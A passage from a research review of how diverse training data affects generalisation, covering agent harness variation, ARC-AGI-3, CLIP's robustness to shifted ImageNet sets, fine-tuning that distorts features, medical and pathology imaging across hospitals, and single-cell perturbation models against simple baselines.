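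They divided the harness into five parts: instructions, tools, form of feedback, memory management, and workflow. Each part had three versions, which gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations. They trained on 18 of these, chosen so that every pair of versions from two different parts appeared together exactly twice. The tasks and the number of training steps stayed the same.

Training with 18 harnesses instead of one raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average score on three sets of office and computer tasks from 29.8% to 39.0%, and a 30-billion-parameter model's from 37.3% to 42.8%. These averages cover new combinations of the training harnesses' parts and Claude Code, a commercial harness not used in training. With Claude Code, the smaller model's score on the main set of tasks rose from 39.0% to 45.4%. On that set, the larger model trained with 18 harnesses scored only 0.2 points below the one trained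 with a single harness when both used that harness.

Choosing the combinations well worked better than including more of them. On the main set of tasks, the smaller model scored 52.8% on new combinations after training with the 18 chosen harnesses and 47.9% after training with 18 random ones. Training with all 243 also gave worse results than the chosen 18, even though it included the combinations used in the test. The number of training steps was fixed, so each harness appeared about 13 times less often. The small networks in the integer world had a similar problem when their training was split among sixteen tasks instead of eight.

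This is one of the clearest benefits of varied training found in research on agents. It came from varying the tools and instructions while keeping the type of work the same. Xi and colleagues also varied the work, and found much less transfer.

### Frontier models and tests built to be unfamiliar

All the reinforcement learning results above come from open Qwen models with at most 32 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which even random rewards improved these models' maths, though the effect was much weaker in other model families. Transfer into maths may therefore be unusually easy for Qwen models. Larger models may also transfer more, since results improved with size in some of these studies, but five environments and two small model sizes are too few to predict this.

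*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) proves useful lower limits on a trained model's accuracy, within 6 to 11% of the measured accuracy. But these limits apply only to new problems of the same kind as the training problems. For a different kind, the method needs a labelled sample of the new problems, so it can certify transfer only after the model has been tested on them.

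The leading companies' models do well on a far wider range of tasks than any model in these experiments. But their training data is not public, so outsiders can't remove a domain and retrain, or even check whether a task was in the data. A high score on a new task could reflect either a general ability to learn or very broad training data.

One response is to build tests that are unlikely to resemble anything in the training data. The ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so players have to experiment to learn what the actions do and what counts as winning. People could solve all of the games, while the leading models at the time scored below 1%. A model that wins but takes many more actions than people need also gets a low score. Much stronger models have since replaced those tested at launch, so the launch results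 don't measure what current systems can do.

The launch results show that training on a wide range of text, code and tool use had not been enough for models to learn these games quickly. Higher scores later would be harder to interpret. Once a test's format is public, developers can generate thousands of similar games for training, and a model may then improve because the format is familiar, as the newer models did on multiple-choice exams. To tell whether a model has become better at learning new games or is only familiar with the format, testers would need to keep changing the kind of game as well as the individual games.

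## Tests on shifted data in vision, medicine and biology

When a hospital replaces its scanner, models trained on images from the old one undergo a distribution shift. Tests on such data are realistic because these shifts occur in ordinary use. But a second hospital may differ from the first in its equipment, its patients, how common each disease is, and how its doctors label borderline cases. Equipment changes the images, disease rates change how often each label occurs, and labelling habits change which label a given image gets. If accuracy is ten points lower at the second hospital, the drop alone doesn't show how much each difference contributed.

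### CLIP on shifted versions of ImageNet

Researchers have studied natural shifts most closely in image classification. ImageNet, long the standard test, has over a million training photographs in 1,000 categories. Researchers later built test sets with the same categories but different images. ImageNetV2 contains new photographs collected by repeating the original process. ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions, and ObjectNet shows objects from random angles against random backgrounds.

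Models trained on ImageNet typically lost about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, and several years of research had not reduced the loss. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, lost only 6. It learned from 400 million captioned web images. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, another does the same for a caption, and training makes the lists similar when the image and caption belong together. To classify a photograph zero-shot, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest.

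Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, investigated the cause. They used a measure called effective robustness, because a model that does better on ImageNet usually does better on the shifted sets too:

effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted set − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

The function β gives the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary ImageNet model with the same ImageNet score. If models that score 75% on ImageNet usually score 63% on ImageNetV2, a model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2 has an effective robustness of 6 points.

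The team tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness. Earlier studies had already shown that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, which is evidence against dataset size as the cause. To test the effect of language, the team recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. It then trained one network on the photographs with their text and another on the same photographs with category labels. The two networks were equally robust, and both were much less robust than CLIP.

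The team also tried removing language from a set of 15 million Flickr images that does produce robust models. It pre-trained a network on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million whose captions contained exactly one category name. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. Neither the wording of the test phrases nor CLIP's method of matching images with captions explained its robustness.

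The remaining explanation was the training data. Fang and colleagues concluded that language helps only indirectly, by making it easy to collect diverse images without labelling them. Their experiments convincingly show that the choice of images matters most, but they don't show which property of the images is responsible, because the datasets differed in many ways besides diversity.

### How much depends on having seen sketches

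Web images include plenty of sketches, so CLIP may do well on sketches because it trained on them. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, using LAION, a public collection of web images and captions. For each ImageNet-Sketch test image, they removed every LAION training image that was more similar to it than its closest match in ImageNet's training set. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million images. CLIP's accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%, while an ordinary model trained on ImageNet with the same ImageNet score would be expected to reach about 14%.

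The team had removed only close matches, so the result was weaker evidence against similarity as the main explanation than it seemed. They might have removed a sketch of a dog but left thousands of sketches of other animals. Several of the same researchers corrected this in a second study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024). They labelled thousands of images by hand as natural photographs, renditions or ambiguous, and trained classifiers to sort the rest. At least 6.4% of the earlier "pruned" dataset turned out to be renditions.

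They then trained CLIP on 57 million natural images with almost no renditions, and it scored 17.8% on cleaned test sets of renditions. When they replaced 13 million of the natural images with renditions, keeping the total the same, the score rose to 40.8%, while accuracy on natural images fell only from 39.7% to 39.0%. The relative loss from leaving out renditions was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so adding more natural images is unlikely to reduce this loss.

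Training on more photographs still helped, because models then needed far fewer renditions to reach a given score on renditions. As with language models learning Python, pre-training on related data replaced some but not all of the target data.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, separated the effect of training on sketches from the effect of training on many styles. They trained CLIP models on training sets of comparable size, each containing photographs of every category plus a different selection of clip art, infographics, paintings, quick doodles and sketches. All the models then classified sketches from the same set of categories (the "tested categories" in the table).

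| Training images besides photographs | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| None | 19.5% |
| Sketches of other categories among the possible answers | 19.2% |
| Four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Four other styles, sketches of other categories among the possible answers | 28.1% |
| Four other styles, sketches of categories that are not possible answers | 36.9% |
| Four other styles, sketches that include the tested categories | 44.3% |

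Training on four other styles closed about 43% of the gap between the model that saw only photographs and the one that saw sketches of the tested categories. Diverse training can therefore help with a style that is absent from the training data. But some styles helped a lot, while others slightly lowered accuracy. Doodles remained hard whatever the mixture, and Kempf and colleagues found that the networks shared few internal features between doodles and other styles.

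Adding sketches of some categories to the training data made the models slightly worse at classifying sketches of others. This is probably because, when every training sketch shows one of a few categories, a model can learn that any sketch must belong to one of them. Sketches of categories outside the list of possible answers avoid this problem, and they raised accuracy by 8.8 points compared with sketches of categories on the list.

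The study also qualifies the claim that language plays no direct role. Ordinary classifiers trained with labels became more robust as the number of styles grew, but CLIP models did consistently better.

CLIP also struggles with new combinations of familiar objects. *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) tested a CLIP model on synthetic images that each contained a pair of concepts. The study measured how much more often each pair of words appeared together in training captions than they would by chance. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.99 with this measure, even though the model had seen each concept separately. Larger models did only slightly better.

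Since web-scale training sets now cover the old shifts, researchers have designed new ones. *LAION-C* (2025) distorts images in ways meant to be unfamiliar to models trained on web data, and current models found these distortions harder than those in an older test, ImageNet-C. A model fine-tuned on the same distortions did well, so the images still contained enough information to classify them. The distortions are artificial, but the results support the same conclusion as the experiments on renditions, that web-trained models are robust mainly to the kinds of change found in their training data.

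### How fine-tuning can damage good features

Adapting a robust model to a task can make it lose its robustness. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) attributes this to the usual method, in which the developer replaces the network's last layer with a randomly initialized one, then trains the whole network on the target data.

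Suppose, for example, that each input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the right answer is their sum. Pre-training has found the perfect feature, h = x₁ + x₂, so the new output weight v should be 1, but it happens to start at 2. x₂ is always zero in the target data but varies in the shifted data.

1. The model predicts 2x₁ on the target data when the answer is x₁, so its early errors are large.
2. Training corrects them by changing both v and the feature. Each change to a weight inside the feature is proportional to the error, to v, and to the input that the weight multiplies. The weight on x₁ therefore changes a lot, while the weight on x₂ never changes because x₂ is always zero.
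3. With very small training steps, the model ends at v = 1.82 and h = 0.55x₁ + x₂. Since 1.82 × 0.55 is 1, it fits the target data perfectly.
4. On shifted data it predicts x₁ + 1.82x₂, which overstates the effect of x₂ by 82%.

The output layer has adapted to the altered part of the feature and no longer matches the part that stayed the same. If the developer freezes the feature and trains only v, then v settles at 1 and the model's predictions are correct everywhere. Fine-tuning the whole network from that point does no harm, because there is no error left to correct.

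Real features are never perfect, so some error remains and fine-tuning still changes the features, but much less. Kumar and colleagues tested this on ten shifted datasets. In one, the target data were satellite images of North America and the shifted data came from Africa and Europe. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | New data like the target data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the whole network | 85.1% | 59.3% |
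| Train only the output layer | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Train the output layer first, then the whole network | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, because the team tried several learning rates for each dataset. Even when they used the shifted test data to choose the learning rate and stopping point for fine-tuning, the average was still only 61.3%. On Living-17, a set of animal photographs, features moved about a twentieth as far with the two-stage method as with ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning also moved the features of target images more than those of shifted images, as the theory predicts, but only by about 13%, so this part of the explanation has weaker support.

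The damage from fine-tuning depends on the size of the shift. When pre-trained models were adapted to sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings, fine-tuning scored 55.5% and training only the output layer scored 79.7%. Fine-tuning did better on two test sets that closely imitate the target data, including ImageNetV2. Freezing the features also works only if they are already good enough for the task. For the robot that learned to pour water, freezing the visual features reduced the score to zero.

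Another remedy, WiSE-FT, averages the weights of the fine-tuned model with those of the original one. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) lists its accuracy for one CLIP model as 81.7% on ImageNet and 64.4% on average over four shifted test sets. When Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP model of the same design in the ordinary way, it also scored 81.7% on ImageNet but averaged 48% over four shifted sets. The teams trained their models separately, so the difference is approximate.

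### Medical images and the value of few labels

Labelled medical images are scarce because doctors have to label them. For years, developers started from networks pre-trained on ImageNet, even though medical images look very different from everyday photographs. *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this pre-training helped, using about 200,000 photographs of the retina and a similar number of chest X-rays.

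The tests measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. Guessing at random gives an AUC of 50%. On the retinal photographs, pre-training raised the AUC of ResNet-50, a standard large network, from 96.4% to 96.7%. It raised the AUC of networks between a third and a twentieth of the usual size by at most 0.1 percentage points. On the X-rays, pre-training slightly improved results for some conditions and slightly worsened them for others.

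With only 5,000 retinal photographs, pre-training raised ResNet-50's score from 92.2% to 94.6%. But a smaller network reached 93.6% from scratch, so pre-training's advantage over the best from-scratch network was only 1.0 point. A large part of the apparent benefit came from using a network that was too big for the data. Raghu and colleagues also found that the networks reused pre-trained features mostly in their lowest layers, and that copying only the typical size of the pre-trained weights, without the features, made training faster.

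A recent comparison found much larger gains. Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2026), in *Compact vision models match domain-specific foundation models*, trained newer kinds of network on four retinal tasks:

| Task | Images | Pre-trained | From scratch | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight conditions in cross-sectional scans | 24,000 | 96.9% | 91.8% | 5.2 |
| Glaucoma | 114,381 | 90.7% | 81.5% | 9.1 |
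| Diabetic macular oedema | 2,264 | 98.1% | 87.4% | 10.7 |
| Severity of diabetic retinopathy | 143,669 | 67.1% | 48.7% | 18.4 |

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, partly because accuracy at choosing among five grades of disease can change far more than AUC for a yes-or-no question. The 2026 study also used almost no image augmentation (random alterations that make a training set more varied), which probably hurt the from-scratch networks most. It averaged eight or nine pre-trained models but only four from-scratch ones, and it used customary learning rates instead of searching for the best. The gain from pre-training is probably real, but a better-tuned baseline might reduce it.

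Isztl and colleagues also compared networks pre-trained on everyday photographs with RETFound, which is about eleven times larger and was pre-trained on retinal images. RETFound was best only at grading diabetic retinopathy, with 71.2% accuracy against 69.6% for the best smaller network.

Specialised pre-training seems to help more when labels are scarce. *Classification of Inherited Retinal Diseases Using Artificial Intelligence Models* found that RETFound beat a similar type of network pre-trained on ImageNet, and attributes the difference to its small training set. The review *Artificial intelligence in corneal endothelial disease and endothelial keratoplasty* describes a retinal model that learned from 1.6 million unlabelled images and then matched conventional training with far fewer labels. *Confounder-Matched Deep Learning on Cardiac CT* cites studies in which pre-training on medical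 scans helped most when there were few cases, but notes that ImageNet pre-training remains competitive.

How developers adapt the model also matters when labels are few. In *Comparative Analysis of General-Purpose vs. Domain-Specific Multimodal Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, RETFound did substantially better on a small dataset when the researchers trained only its output layer.

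### Images from hospitals outside the training set

Isztl and colleagues trained and tested their models on parts of the same datasets, so their results don't show how well the models would work at an unfamiliar hospital. Studies that test this have had mixed results. *A systematic review of vision and vision-language foundation models in ophthalmology* found that several eye-imaging models kept their high performance on outside datasets. *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology*, another review, includes a cancer model for CT scans that reached an AUC of 94.4% at judging whether lung nodules were malignant. When the same model predicted two-year survival from lung cancer in two outside groups of patients, its AUC was only 63.8% and 65.3%. The change of hospital may not explain the lower scores, because survival also depends on things a scan doesn't show.

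Researchers have studied the causes more closely in pathology, where models classify microscope images of stained tissue. Laboratories stain and scan slides differently, so each hospital's images have a recognisable look. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined the features of ten models pre-trained on such images. All ten strongly encoded which hospital an image came from, and a classifier could identify the hospital more accurately than the type of cancer.

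As a result, when a model misclassified a cancer, it tended to confuse it with other kinds of cancer from the same hospital. For example, a breast tumour from hospital A might have features closer to those of a lung tumour from hospital A than to those of a breast tumour from hospital B. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that for nine of the ten models, a classifier could identify the hospital with 93–99% accuracy. Under the domain-adaptation bound, hospitals that are this easy to tell apart have a large distance between them, so good results at one guarantee little about results at another.

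More pre-training data seems to reduce the problem without solving it. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* also describes a comparison of 20 models in which robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877 and correlated with the amount of training data (0.692). Performance still dropped at some hospitals after the researchers standardised the stain colours and corrected the features for differences between hospitals.

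Making the networks larger appears to help less. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (2026) altered images in staining and other ways, and found only weak correlations between a model's size and its robustness (0.15 to 0.55). Improvement stopped at about 300 to 600 million parameters. The study attributes the remaining differences to diverse pre-training and good data. That is plausible, but published models differ in data, design and training at once, and no one retrained a model on data from fewer hospitals to isolate the effect of diversity.

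### Single-cell models and simple baselines

Several teams have pre-trained large networks on measurements of how active each gene is in millions of individual cells. One proposed use is to predict the effect of a perturbation, in which an experimenter turns a gene up or down. With 19,264 measured genes, there are about 186 million possible pairs to perturb, far too many to test in a laboratory.

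Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five pre-trained models, including scGPT and scFoundation, and two other neural networks with some very simple methods. Their first test used an experiment that turned up 100 single genes and 124 pairs. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of the other 62 pairs. There were two baselines:

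- **No change.** Every gene stays as active as in an untreated cell.
- **Additive.** The effect of a pair is the sum of the two single effects, on a logarithmic scale: y(A and B) = y(A) + y(B) − y(untreated).

All seven networks had substantially larger errors than the additive method, which used no data on pairs. This is partly because adding the effects is usually about right. Only 5,035 of the 124,000 measured responses, or 4%, clearly differed from the sum. A more complex model should be able to predict these exceptions, but none of the networks predicted them better than the no-change method did. For most genes, the predictions of scGPT and two of the other pre-trained models didn't vary with the perturbation.

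The second test asked for the effect of perturbing a single gene that the models had never seen perturbed. One baseline predicts the average response over all the perturbations in the training data. The other is a linear model:

Y ≈ G · W · Pᵀ + b

Y holds the activity of each gene after each perturbation, and b is each gene's average. G describes each measured gene with ten numbers, P does the same for each perturbation, and W sets how the two interact. For an unseen perturbation, the model uses the perturbed gene's row in G, which comes from how that gene responded when other genes were perturbed. None of the neural networks consistently beat either the average or the linear model.

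The team then used the linear model to test whether pre-training had taught scGPT and scFoundation anything useful. They replaced G with the gene descriptions from one of these models. This version beat the average, but it did not consistently beat the linear model that learned G from the training data. The only version that consistently beat all the others took P from a separate set of perturbation experiments. In two of the three tests, these experiments used a different cell type, and predictions were more accurate for genes that behaved similarly in both types.

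Pre-training on the right data therefore did transfer between cell types, in a model with no neural network. However, this problem was easier than the one the large models faced, because the other experiments already included perturbations of the same genes.

Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also report a simple method that beats the best neural networks. *Systema* found that simple averages did about as well as scGPT and two other networks on ten datasets. Earlier claims of success relied on comparisons with weaker methods. For unseen single genes, for example, *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* compared its network with the no-change method, a method based on a gene network, and CPA, an older neural network that wasn't designed for unseen perturbations.

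Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues acknowledge that they used only four datasets. Most of these came from cancer cells, which the developers of one model, Geneformer, had deliberately left out of its pre-training. They also kept perturbations that may not have worked. A stronger objection is that an average over 1,000 genes favors cautious predictions, while a drug researcher may only want to know which few genes change most. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues also tried other sets of genes and another measure, with the same overall result. But *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, a 2026 review, cites newer studies that found measures on which the pre-trained models do better, and treats the question as open.

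No 2026 result among these studies reverses the finding. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* adds another case where a simple method is competitive, on four datasets where the treatment is known but the group of cells is new. It compares the method with specialised networks, not models pre-trained on millions of cells, so it is evidence that simple baselines are strong but does not test pre-training.

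### What separated the successes from the failures

Many of these results depend on whether the pre-training data varied in the same way as the target data. Web images vary in style, so CLIP could handle sketches. scGPT and Geneformer were pre-trained on huge numbers of cells, but *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* notes that these cells were not perturbed. Such data can show that two genes are usually active together without showing whether changing one would change the other. The theory of causal models gives the same reason why unlimited examples from one source may not be enough, and it would explain why a small amount of perturbation data was more useful than a large collection of ordinary cells.

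Pathology models still encoded which hospital a slide came from, even after training on large, varied collections. A likely reason is that their training didn't reward ignoring it. Captions and category labels give a photograph and a sketch of a dog the same name, which pushes a network towards features that both share. Training on unlabelled slides doesn't push a network towards features shared across hospitals in this way. Researchers could test this explanation by pre-training one model with labels that link the same disease across hospitals, and another on the same slides without those labels.
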